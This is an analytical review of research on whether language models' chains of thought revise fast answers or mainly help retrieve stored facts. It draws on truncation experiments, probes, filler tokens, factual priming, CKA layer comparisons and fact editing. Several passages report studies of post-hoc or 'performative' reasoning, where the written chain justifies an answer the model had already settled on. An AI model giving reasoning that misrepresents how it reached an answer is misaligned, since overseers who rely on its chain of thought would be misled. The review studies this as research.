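Psychologists usually test whether deliberation revises intuition by asking the same person the same question twice. Valerie Thompson and colleagues introduced this two-response procedure in 2011. Participants give the first answer that comes to mind, then take as long as they like and answer again.

Bago and De Neys, whose work Jarrett describes, did more to stop people deliberating before their first answer. They set a three-second deadline in one experiment, and in another they also made people memorise a pattern of dots on a grid. One puzzle was whether a strong person from a group of 995 IT technicians and 5 boxers is more likely to be a technician or a boxer. The stereotype suggests a boxer, but the numbers favour a technician.

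About half the time, people were wrong at first and stayed wrong. They corrected a wrong first answer in about 10% of cases and were right immediately in about 30%, so roughly three quarters of the correct final answers had been right from the start. People who felt less sure of their first answer took longer over the second and changed it more often. Critics could object that three seconds is long enough for a little deliberation, which would make intuition look better than it is.

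Even in people, then, slow thinking that revises a fast answer, the sequence that gives "reasoning adjustment" its name, seems to be the exception. The procedure can show this because each person knows their first answer when giving the second. Language models can also work from their first answer. In *Thinker*, Chung, Du and Fu (2025) trained models to answer within a strict token limit, evaluate that answer, refine it at length and then summarise the result. This raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5 1.5B from 24.9% to 27.9%, but the trained model's first answers, with fewer than 1,000 tokens, scored 26.8% on their own. The refinement that Yang and colleagues' formula describes therefore added about one percentage point, although a first answer of several hundred tokens is hardly fast in their sense.

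### Cutting the chain of thought short

For models that haven't had such training, researchers can look for revision inside a single chain of thought. They cut the chain at many points, each time closing the thinking block and forcing an answer, to see what the model would have answered at each stage. Cutting before the first word gives a fast answer under the same prompt as the slow one, whereas Yang and colleagues used a different prompt for each.

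In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues altered models' chains of thought, for example by truncating them, paraphrasing them or replacing them with filler. According to Liu, Williams-King and colleagues in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026), these changes sometimes but not always changed the final answer. Liu and colleagues call reasoning post-hoc if the model didn't need it to reach its answer. Such a model settles on an answer before the chain or early in it, and the rest of the text justifies that answer.

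How often the answer changes depends heavily on the task. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made four Qwen3 models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B at two levels of effort give an answer after every sentence of the chain of thought. The answer changed at least once on 32–50% of multiple-choice questions and 69–92% of mathematics problems with numeric answers, but on at most 13% of tasks that required picking a software tool from a list. The abstract's average of 32% for the smallest model, Qwen3 4B, does not show this range, and the paper's title describes tool selection much better than mathematics.

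Many of the changes are too brief to count as revisions. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3 4B's answer changed an average of 3.6 times per chain, often switching to another option for a sentence or two and then back. When Datta and colleagues counted only changes that lasted several sentences, the average fell to 0.6. They had recorded the most probable option each time, so random sampling of the forced answer can't explain the changes. When two options were almost equally probable, a little more text was enough to change the answer, as a change of prompt might be in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

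In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues found a similar contrast between easy and hard questions. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B with forced answers and with probes, small classifiers that predict the final answer from the network's internal activity. On MMLU questions, both methods could usually predict the final answer from the beginning of the chain, long before another model reading the text could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the predictions began near chance and improved gradually as the chain went on.

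Two of DeepSeek-R1's chains illustrate the difference. When asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe predicted the final answer with more than 90% confidence before the first pass, and its prediction never changed. In the other chain, the model had to work out what a certain print command outputs in Python 3. The probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model considered the options. At step 38, the model noted the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction moved to another answer. This is the kind of revision that Yang and colleagues' formula requires.

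Phrases that sound like second thoughts also tend to be rarer when the probe is confident throughout a chain. The probe stayed at least 90% confident in 215 of 522 MMLU chains, and backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations were less than half as frequent per step in those chains as in the others. However, Boppana and colleagues found no consistent order between such phrases and shifts in the probe's prediction, so the phrases can't be used to locate a revision.

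*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence for late justification. Li and colleagues used the internal activity of nine models to estimate when each became committed to the right answer, and compared this with when the answer appeared in the text. The two agreed on only 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches they detected, the text continued while the internal signal barely changed. They also report that the committed answer never changed during those steps, which is almost guaranteed because the steps were selected for their steady signal. A stronger result is that replacing the text of these steps with other text left accuracy essentially unchanged.

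Some of a model's thinking can be recognized as unnecessary only in hindsight. Lorup forced Qwen3.5-9B to answer after every 2,048 tokens of thinking and looked for the point after which every forced answer matched the final one. On two large sets of problems, 54% and 64% of the thinking came after that point. But stopping as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed lowered accuracy by 9.2 points on the harder set and 2.4 on the other. The model often kept an answer for thousands of tokens before changing it for the better. When its final answer was wrong, it had also usually settled on that answer early, and 59% of its thinking came afterward without changing it.

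In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, seven reasoning models, most of them from 2026, answered multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks. They averaged 53.4% when forced to answer with no thinking, 65.5% with a limit of 500 tokens, 71.7% with 1,500 and 76.9% with their full reasoning. Half of the gain came within the first 500 tokens, but more than a fifth came after 1,500.

*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports the same pattern of early progress and late changes. When the researchers kept only the first quarter of each chain, nearly half of the solutions that had been right stayed right. They infer that later steps contribute little, but the result also means that more than half of the right solutions depended on the other three quarters. Shorter chains also corrected more of the originally wrong answers. In some of those cases, the model had presumably reached the right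 answer and then abandoned it, which is real overthinking, though lucky guesses would have the same effect.

Comparing only the first and last answers can miss a revision. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) tested whether reasoning models take "some" to mean "some but not all", as people often do in conversation, or accept the literal meaning, which allows for all. EXAONE-Deep chose the conversational reading in 61.5% of cases after 128 tokens of thinking, but in only 17.9% by the end. Smaller models favoured this reading more strongly early in the chain of thought than they did without thinking, then moved back to the literal one, so the chain partly produced the answer that was later revised.

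Forced answers are an imperfect record of what a model has worked out. *OS-Pruner* reports that some models, when cut off very early, continue thinking in the answer section, so the evaluator has to constrain the answer as well. A constrained answer can also miss what the chain has already established. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, another model, Jev, which picks an option without writing anything, read the same unfinished chains. On the questions cut off at 1,500 tokens, Jev was right about 65% of the time, while the models that had written the chains were right 56% of the time. Jev answers these questions well even without a chain, so its lead doesn't come entirely from reading the chains better. Still, a wrong forced answer is only weak evidence that the chain has made no progress.

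Yang and colleagues could run this test on their own models. They would force an answer before the first word of each slow run and after every few sentences, then count a correction only if a lasting wrong answer changed to the right one. On mathematics, they might find that the models rarely have a real answer at the start. In *Reasoning Theater*, the probe's accuracy for the smallest DeepSeek model (1.5 billion parameters, derived from Qwen2.5) started near chance even on MMLU and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain. Such a model still outputs a letter when forced to answer immediately, but its chain of thought must produce an answer before it can revise one.

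## Whether the gain from slow thinking is reasoning

A chain of thought could also raise accuracy by helping a model retrieve something it has stored. Yang and colleagues rule this out by definition, because they attribute the whole difference between slow and fast accuracy to reasoning. Let $K$ be the share of questions that a model gets right by retrieving the answer, and $R$ the share that it gets right by working the answer out. Leaving guesses and shortcuts aside, the gain is then:

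$$\delta = (K_{\text{slow}} - K_{\text{fast}}) + (R_{\text{slow}} - R_{\text{fast}})$$

The gain measures the reasoning in the slow answers only if $K_{\text{slow}} = K_{\text{fast}}$ and $R_{\text{fast}} = 0$. Latent reasoning puts $R_{\text{fast}}$ above zero in many models. Testing whether retrieval is the same in both modes requires questions that can't be answered by reasoning. SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, has many of these, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. If a chain of thought added only reasoning, it would not change accuracy on such questions.

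### Thinking about single facts

Gekhman and colleagues put such questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, with reasoning on and off and no access to search. They used the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA-Verified, 903 of which need only one fact. SimpleQA-Verified is a corrected subset of SimpleQA. Another 1,000 questions came from EntityQuestions, which builds questions by inserting names into templates. They chose four templates (a book's author, a person's spouse, a product's maker and a musician's label) because the answers are unambiguous and hard to guess.

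For each question they sampled up to 100 answers in each mode and calculated pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is right. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers are right, the standard estimate is:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If 3 out of 100 answers are right, pass@1 is 3%, pass@10 is 27% and pass@100 is 100%. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for a large $k$ shows whether the model can produce the right answer at all. All three models did better with reasoning than without it on both benchmarks, and the gap often widened as $k$ grew. If reasoning only made a fairly likely answer likelier, the gap would have closed, since many attempts without reasoning would find the answer too. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k.

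A high pass@k could also come from variety, because a hundred different guesses are more likely to include the right answer than a hundred similar ones. More variety should produce an occasional right answer without making the model reliable, but Calderon and colleagues found on their Wikipedia facts that models with built-in reasoning answered the same question correctly more consistently when they thought first. Ordinary accuracy also rose in the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it went from 20.6% to about 28% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to about 57% on EntityQuestions. Nearly all of that gain is $K_{\text{slow}} - K_{\text{fast}}$, which the fast/slow split would count as reasoning.

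Some SimpleQA-Verified questions do need several steps, so perhaps those produced the gain. To compare them with the rest, the researchers took a weighted average of the relative improvement in pass@k over all values of $k$ up to 100. If $p_k$ is pass@k with reasoning on and $q_k$ is pass@k with reasoning off, and the weights from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050, the average is:

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{5050}\sum_{k=1}^{100} k\left(\frac{p_k}{q_k} - 1\right)$$

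Weighting by $k$ puts three quarters of the weight on values of $k$ above 50, so $\Omega$ mostly describes what a model can reach in many attempts. Gains were no larger on questions that the benchmark labels as multi-step or as requiring reasoning than on simple ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the confidence interval for the gain on complex questions included zero. There were few complex questions, so the intervals were wide and a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. But about nine in ten questions were simple, and gains appeared on these too, so breaking up complex questions can't be the main source of the gain.

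Measured by $\Omega$, weaker models gained more from reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues infer that weaker models have more knowledge they can't reach without reasoning. They may be right, but $\Omega$ divides by the score without reasoning, which favours models that start low. The plain difference in points also has a fault, because strong models have little room to gain.

### Extra computation

The researchers then tested which part of the chain helps. They replaced each chain that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again.

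| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ordinary accuracy | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Filler in place of the chain | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning on | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The bottom row omits 25 of the SimpleQA-Verified questions and 39 from the other benchmark, so it is only roughly comparable to the other rows. Still, meaningless filler text seems to account for most of the gain in ordinary accuracy, 5.6 of about 7 points on SimpleQA-Verified and 9.7 of about 11 on the other benchmark. Gekhman and colleagues emphasise that filler never fully matches real reasoning, and the gap is clearer when the model has many attempts. But the fast/slow split scores only one answer per question, and on that measure filler came close to matching real reasoning.

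A model might do better in reasoning mode because it had more training in that mode. To check this, the researchers also tried a single "Let me think." with reasoning on, and the model did consistently worse than with the full-length filler. The two conditions differ only in length, so the extra length must help, presumably by giving the network more positions to compute at. The gains of 5.6 and 9.7 points may still include some benefit from the mode itself, because the baseline had reasoning off.

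One example question was what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With reasoning off, the model answered 2019. With reasoning on, it restated the question, wrote a plan for a search it couldn't carry out, and gave the correct answer, 2018. Full-length filler also produced 2018, but the short filler produced a wrong answer. Because a model could easily land on a neighbouring year by chance, the example illustrates the effect but is weak evidence for it. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler grew up to 2,048 tokens and then declined.

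Early experiments found no benefit from filler, but *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that recent large models can use it without any training for it. Jang and colleagues found the same ability in models with as few as 1.7 billion parameters. The wording of the filler also matters, because some kinds change a model's behaviour in ways that extra computation can't fully explain, according to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026). The short filler is a useful control for this effect because it has the same wording as the long one.

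Nobody has observed what Gemini 2.5 Flash computes while it reads many repetitions of "Let me think." It could be latent reasoning, but on a question about one fact it is more likely a longer search for that fact. On competition mathematics, however, performance depended mostly on the content of the chain of thought. When He, Fan and colleagues replaced the chains with filler on MATH-500, their models lost 52 to 60 points.

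### Factual priming

On single-fact questions, the chains contained candidate answers, descriptions of searches or facts about the topic, but rarely derivations. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve, which they call factual priming. The idea comes from psychology, where thinking of one concept is supposed to make related concepts easier to recall.

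To test it, they had a model extract the facts from each chain and remove any that only repeated the question. They also removed statements that revealed the right answer or the answer the model had chosen. Gemini 2.5 Flash then received the question and the remaining facts, with reasoning off. As a control, it received a text of the same length that repeated "There is no factual information in the context."

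The facts helped considerably more than the control text and recovered most of the gain in pass@k, although the model wrote no chain of thought of its own. Putting the list of facts into the thinking block with reasoning turned on worked even better, and on EntityQuestions it matched full reasoning with far less text. Because the list could still mention the answer in another context, the researchers also removed every fact that contained the answer. This reduced the benefit, but the remaining facts still clearly beat the control text.

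One question asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning off, the model answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, it listed the kings and correctly answered Birendra. With reasoning off, it also answered Birendra when given that list with the entry containing the answer removed, but it named the seventh king when given a control text of equal length. This is not the purest case of recall, because finding the tenth entry in a numbered list could fairly be called reasoning. A better example would be a fact about a singer's career that helps the model recall her label.

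One could also count any deliberate search of memory as reasoning, as Kahneman does when he assigns such searches to System 2. The reasoning gain would then include better access to knowledge, and subtracting fast accuracy from slow accuracy would no longer separate knowledge retrieval from reasoning.

False facts that the model recalls seem to mislead it. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in each chain. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of final answers were right when all the facts were correct, and 26.4% when at least one was invented. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

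Hard questions probably produce both more invented facts and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared chains for the same question. They plotted the accuracy of chains with invented facts against the accuracy of chains with correct ones. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where a slope of 1 would mean no effect. This effect is much weaker than the overall figures suggest, and the slopes may still overstate it. Some questions had as few as ten chains of each kind, and chance errors in the accuracies on the horizontal axis flatten a fitted line even if invented facts have no effect. Keeping only chains whose facts were all correct would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions.

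### Training a model to recall

If thinking helps a model remember, training might make the model better at using it for that. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Melody Ma and John Hewitt first measured how much thinking contributes to recall. They compared three open models' performance with normal thinking and with an empty thinking block, which made the models answer immediately. The questions came from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches.

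| Model | TriviaQA, empty / thinking | Natural Questions, empty / thinking | MATH, empty / thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2% / 60.1% | 24.6% / 30.7% | 25.9% / 80.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 41.4% / 55.1% | 23.1% / 28.0% | 71.6% / 85.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 11.8% / 12.7% | 6.8% / 7.4% | 65.5% / 64.9% |

The empty block lowered scores on the two recall benchmarks by an average of 6.9 percentage points. The mathematics column suggests that it didn't always prevent written reasoning. A model with 1.5 billion parameters is unlikely to solve 65.5% of competition problems without writing out steps, so it probably worked them out in the visible answer. If it did the same with trivia, the comparison understates what thinking adds. An empty block may also be unfamiliar to models that always think, which would make the comparison overstate what thinking adds.

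Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised recall by a further 0.8 points on average, even though the models were already reasoning. The phrase slightly lowered the three open models' mathematics scores. Ma and Hewitt conclude that models already reason about as well as they can in mathematics, where they have had the most training, but not in recall. GPT-5.2 doesn't fit this account, since the phrase raised its mathematics score by 1.2 points, at least as much as its recall score.

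They then trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA questions with reinforcement learning. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and properly formatted, and the content of the chain didn't count. Accuracy on new TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. The model also improved on benchmarks it hadn't trained on, from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions and from 25.5% to 27.6% on HotpotQA. On SimpleQA it went from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be chance. Training the model to imitate its own successful chains helped less, bringing TriviaQA to 63.8%. (Under exact matching, the gain from reinforcement learning on TriviaQA was 27.1 points, but much of that came from learning to give the answer in the expected form.)

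The transfer to other benchmarks suggests that the model got better at using what it had stored, since learning trivia answers would rarely help with unrelated questions. Yet its chains of thought didn't look better reasoned. They grew from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and often the right answer appeared sooner. Before training, the model attributed *Plain Tales from the Hills* to an "Abdul Hamid" after several sentences of doubt. Afterwards, its whole chain was "Answer: Rudyard Kipling." Under the fast/slow split, this improvement would probably count as better reasoning, because the answer came after a chain of thought, even a nearly empty one.

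### Can reasoning fill a gap in knowledge?

These results conflict with the view of Yang and colleagues that reasoning cannot make up for missing knowledge and only adds noise.

The best support for them comes from Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, who had 14 reasoning models answer factual questions from memory with different amounts of thinking. For most models, more thinking didn't consistently raise accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, and its accuracy barely changed. But these comparisons are between short and long chains. In an appendix, the same researchers compared thinking with no thinking, and on SimpleQA the results were:

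| Model | Right, without / with thinking | Wrong, without / with thinking | Right among answered, without / with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% / 41.4% | 24.5% / 14.9% | 45% / 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% / 22.1% | 82.4% / 40.6% | 15% / 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% / 22.4% | 29.1% / 48.1% | 30% / 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% / 25.9% | 37.5% / 46.3% | 38% / 36% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.8% / 3.3% | 77.1% / 30.0% | 5% / 10% |
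| Qwen3 14B | 4.0% / 3.4% | 48.6% / 33.1% | 8% / 9% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, shows that the gains differ in kind. GPT-5 got twice as many questions right, and its answers became far more reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the prompt had told to answer only when sure, answered 71% of the questions instead of 42%, with almost the same reliability, so its gain may come only from declining fewer questions. The same cause could explain some of the rise in Flash's ordinary accuracy that Gekhman and colleagues found, but it is less likely to explain a gap that persists over many attempts. The two smaller Qwen models gained nothing.

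Zhao and colleagues also prove that thinking has a limit. Let $A$ be the right answer to a question $c$, $\hat{p}$ the trained model and $\hat{R}$ the answer it finally gives. Mutual information, $I$, measures how much one thing tells you about another. For a fact that nobody could infer from other facts, such as a stranger's birthday, the theorem is:

$$I(A;\hat{R} \mid c) \le I(A;\hat{p} \mid c)$$

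Everything in the chain of thought comes from the question and the weights, so the final answer can't contain more information about the birthday than the weights do. If the weights contain none, the model is guessing, however long it thinks. Reasoning therefore can't supply a missing fact that nothing else implies. But this argument doesn't apply to facts the weights do hold, and Zhao and colleagues say that thinking can help extract those.

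There is also good evidence of noise. While thinking about when a researcher had received an award, GPT-OSS-20B went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005. It invented supporting details, and the answer was wrong. But 95% of the new errors this model made on SimpleQA with more thinking were on questions it had previously declined to answer. The prompt in Yang and colleagues' multiple-choice tests gave no option to decline, so noise could lower accuracy there only by turning right answers into wrong ones. A second round of guessing would account for most of those changes.

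### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement may come from the format of the questions. A multiple-choice question includes the right answer, so a model only has to recognise it. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when the question ran in the same direction as the original text, but 74% when it ran the other way. When the same questions came with four options, reversed ones were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. If the options already help a model retrieve a fact, its fast answer will be right and thinking will have less to recover. Guessing shrinks the gain further, since a model that can't recall the fact still picks the right option a quarter of the time. These effects could explain why gains in history and law were so small, but not why some were negative.

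Training may also explain the gain. Among the models in the main results of Yang and colleagues, only QwQ 32B reasons at length by default. Slow thinking raised its accuracy in 12 of the 13 domains, but lowered the accuracy of Qwen 32B, an ordinary model of the same size, in six. QwQ's overall gain was 6.4 points larger than Qwen's because its slow accuracy was 4.5 points higher and its fast accuracy was 1.8 points lower.

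This is only one pair of models, and other results don't fit. Phi 14B received the ordinary slow prompt and gained in all 13 domains, though by only 0.2 points in political science. Qwen3 8B and 14B have a built-in reasoning mode, but thinking didn't help them on SimpleQA. Training in mathematics and programming may teach a model to write long chains of thought without making it much better at recalling facts, which would explain why training on trivia helped GPT-OSS-20B.

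The best explanation is that the two sides mostly studied different facts. For models with built-in reasoning, Calderon and colleagues report that thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those it hadn't encoded. Thinking will therefore often work in studies of large models and facts from Wikipedia, but mostly fail in studies of small models and obscure facts. The Qwen3 models that got about 4% of SimpleQA right presumably lacked most of the answers.

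*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) provides separate evidence that models have stored some of the facts they fail to recall. It gave models with 8 and 70 billion parameters the first token of the right answer to questions they had got wrong. This hint was enough for them to answer correctly in about 60% of the cases where thinking also helped, but in only 27–34% of the others. However, some answers are easier to guess than others, and both a hint and several attempts at thinking would help a model guess them.

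Thinking also fails to recover some stored facts, more often those from rarely visited Wikipedia pages. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from popular pages and 63.3% of those from rarely visited ones. Thinking recovered about 73% of the popular facts it had missed and 55% of the rare ones. The overall gain was still larger for rare facts, at 20.1 points against 11.3. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that thinking helps most where recall is weakest, but the model also had more rare facts left to recover.

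Missing facts can't be the whole explanation for the results on MMLU. Llama 70B got about 90% of high-school history questions right in fast mode, so it had plenty of knowledge, yet slow thinking lowered its score by 0.7 points in history as a whole and 2.4 in law. The format of the questions is a more plausible reason for the lack of gains here. The small losses could be due to guessing or to the model's lack of training in reasoning.

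### An experiment to decide between them

One experiment could test all three explanations. Researchers would find out which of a set of facts each model has encoded, then ask about every fact in both an open-ended question and a multiple-choice question with four options. They would test hybrid models with reasoning on and off, and compare them with closely related models that have had no reasoning training and that write a chain of thought only when asked.

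If format matters, thinking should help much more with open questions than with multiple choice, even for the same encoded facts. If training matters, the hybrids should gain in both formats and their relatives little in either. If storage matters, gains should be concentrated among encoded facts whatever the format. Several of these explanations could be true at once, and the experiment would show how much each contributes.

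Much of the data already exists. Calderon and colleagues asked their questions in both formats, with and without thinking, and they know which facts each model had encoded. Their study lacks closely matched models with and without training in reasoning, as well as exam questions like those in MMLU. It would also help to add a run with filler in place of the chain. If filler raised scores on law questions as much as a real chain did, it would be hard to call that gain reasoning adjustment.

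## Whether knowledge and reasoning sit in different layers

Accuracy scores don't show whether a chain of thought improved recall or reasoning, so researchers have also looked inside the models. Yang and colleagues conclude that knowledge retrieval takes place mainly in a model's lower layers and reasoning adjustment in its higher layers. If they are right, this supports their distinction between the two without relying on differences in accuracy.

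For every token, a layer receives a list of numbers, called the token's hidden state, and passes on an updated list. In Qwen2.5 7B, each hidden state has 3,584 numbers, and 28 layers update it in turn. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward block, or MLP, processes each token separately. Both add their results to the hidden state instead of replacing it. The hidden state mostly reflects the token itself in the lower layers and more of the surrounding text in the higher ones. The top layer's output determines the probabilities for the next token.

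### Comparing the two modes layer by layer

Yang and colleagues gave Qwen 7B and Llama 8B the same questions with the fast and slow prompts, and compared each layer's activity using centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ hold a layer's hidden states in the fast run, with one row per token, and let $Y$ hold those in the slow run. Subtracting each column's average gives $\tilde{X}$ and $\tilde{Y}$. The next step is to make a table for each run of how closely every token's hidden state resembles every other's:

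$$K_X = \tilde{X}\tilde{X}^{\top}, \qquad K_Y = \tilde{Y}\tilde{Y}^{\top}$$

CKA measures how well the two tables match:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{X,ij}\,K_{Y,ij}}{\lVert K_X\rVert\,\lVert K_Y\rVert}$$

Here $\lVert K\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $K$. The score is 1 if the tables have the same pattern and 0 if they have nothing in common. When each token has only one number, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation. For example, if three tokens have the values 1, 0 and −1 in one run and 1, −1 and 0 in the other, the correlation is 0.5 and CKA is 0.25.

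In both models, CKA stayed level through the lower layers and declined in the higher ones. Yang and colleagues infer that the two modes share knowledge retrieval in the lower layers, and that slow thinking adds reasoning adjustment in the higher layers. This inference assumes that the difference between the runs comes from slow thinking rather than the wording of the prompts, that a lower CKA means a layer is performing a different function, and that what the two modes share is retrieval.

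The wording is a serious problem because Yang and colleagues computed CKA only on the tokens of the question, which come before any written slow thinking. In these models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the text before it, so the chain of thought could not affect the scores. The curves compare how a model processes a question after two different instructions. The slow instruction may already prepare the higher layers for reasoning, but that is different from adjusting an answer.

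Almost any two instructions could produce such curves. The question tokens are identical in both runs, so their hidden states start out the same. Each layer's attention can then add more information from the differing instructions, and the resulting differences carry over to higher layers. Higher layers are also closer to the output, which is a single letter in one mode and a long text in the other. This matters most near the end of the prompt, because within the question both runs are predicting the next word of the same text. Comparing two differently worded fast prompts would show how much of the decline comes from wording alone, but Yang and colleagues report no such control.

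CKA is also a poor guide to what a layer does. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that it detected the similarity between corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starting points, where several other measures failed. But the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes how shifting a single example can bring the CKA of two identical sets of activations close to zero without making their classes harder to separate. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) reports that irrelevant noise can also lower the score, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating features can reduce it to zero.

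High scores can also mislead. If the hidden states for a 100-token question were pure noise in both runs, CKA would still be about 3,584/3,684, or 0.97, because in both tables each token would resemble itself far more than any other. Real hidden states are much less random, and this effect can't explain a decline from layer to layer, but it does make a high score in the lower layers weak evidence of a shared function.

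Even a perfect measure of similarity would not show that the part shared by fast and slow thinking is retrieval. Both modes might do the same latent reasoning in the lower layers, and slow thinking might change what the model retrieves in the higher ones. A fast answer also passes through every layer. If a model reasons in the higher layers, it probably does some reasoning there during a fast answer too, but the definition of fast accuracy as pure knowledge requires that it do none.

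A better test would be to run the slow prompt but replace the higher-layer hidden states of the question tokens with those from the fast run. If the model still wrote a full chain of thought and answered just as well, the differences that CKA detected would have little to do with the reasoning gain.

### Attention, sparsity and probes

Wang and colleagues compared tasks instead of prompts. They gave Qwen2.5 7B the bare questions from their 24 benchmarks, 8 for knowledge and 16 for reasoning, and measured attention entropy and activation sparsity in every layer at the last token. Attention entropy describes how widely the model spreads its attention over the text. It is 0 if all the attention goes to one token and about 4.6 if it is spread evenly over 100 tokens. Activation sparsity is the share of numbers in the hidden state within 0.01 of zero.

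Sparsity in the lowest four layers varied between benchmarks, but the difference between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks was not statistically significant (p = .19). LogiQA, a test of logic, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, were both among the sparsest. The difference was still not significant (p = .21) when Wang and colleagues added "Answer:" to every question so that all the prompts ended in the same token. But this addition greatly changed the order of the benchmarks by sparsity, and the new order had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with the original. Adjusting for question length had hardly changed the order (0.92).

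With so few benchmarks, the test could have missed a moderate difference between the groups. But the effect of the added suffix suggests that the CKA result could also reflect differences in prompt text, since Yang and colleagues' two prompts differed by whole paragraphs.

Wang and colleagues also tracked attention entropy while the model wrote its answers, and found that it fluctuated more in wrong answers than in right ones. On SciQ, a set of science questions that mostly test factual knowledge, this difference was about as large in layer 22 as in layer 3 (0.45 and 0.42 on a scale where 0 means no difference). Factual errors therefore did not show up mainly in the lower layers, although a disturbance there would also affect the layers above.

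The clearest contrast came from linear probes, which Wang and colleagues trained to predict the correct option from the hidden state just before the answer. For Qwen2.5 7B, the best layer's probe beat a strategy of always choosing the most common letter by these margins:

| Benchmark | Main demand | Margin over baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Knowledge | 69 |
| BioMixQA | Knowledge | 22 |
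| LogiQA | Reasoning | 18 |
| MathQA | Reasoning | 11 |

For Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, the probes stayed close to the baseline on both reasoning benchmarks. The two groups of benchmarks originally had different prompts, so Wang and colleagues ran each benchmark with both prompts, and the contrast between the groups remained on average.

A probe can detect little about the answer if the model hasn't yet worked it out. Qwen2.5 7B gets about 95% of SciQ questions right, but on MathQA it scores 39% with the standard prompt and 83% with a chain of thought. The contrast may therefore largely repeat what fast accuracy already shows, which is that mathematics is hard for the model without a chain of thought. It also isn't evidence that the lower layers have a special role in knowledge, because on SciQ and BioMixQA the correct option became easier to read through the middle and late layers. The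 model might retrieve the fact earlier and match it with an option later. Wang and colleagues claim only an association between tasks and internal patterns, because they didn't test the effect of changing anything inside the network.

### Editing facts

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Kevin Meng and colleagues, is one of the papers Yang and colleagues cite as evidence that knowledge resides in lower layers. Meng and colleagues alter the activity inside a network using a method called causal tracing. They start with a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", which the model correctly completes with "Seattle". They then add random noise to the tokens of the subject, "The Space Needle", which makes the right answer very unlikely. Finally, they restore the original activity at one place in the network at a time and record how far the probability of "Seattle"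 recovers.

The causal tracing results pointed to feed-forward blocks in the middle layers, around the 18th. Meng and colleagues then used a method they called ROME to change the weights of a single block and replace one fact with a false one. The false fact carried over best to other wordings when they edited around the 18th layer, which they took as confirmation that the facts were stored there.

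Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this reasoning fact by fact. They traced 652 facts in the 28-layer model GPT-J and edited each one at several depths. ROME achieved on average 99% of the possible change at layer 6, and over 96% at every other layer they tried except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding where tracing had placed the fact raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts also seemed to lie outside the usual editing range of layers 4–9, for example in layers 16–20.

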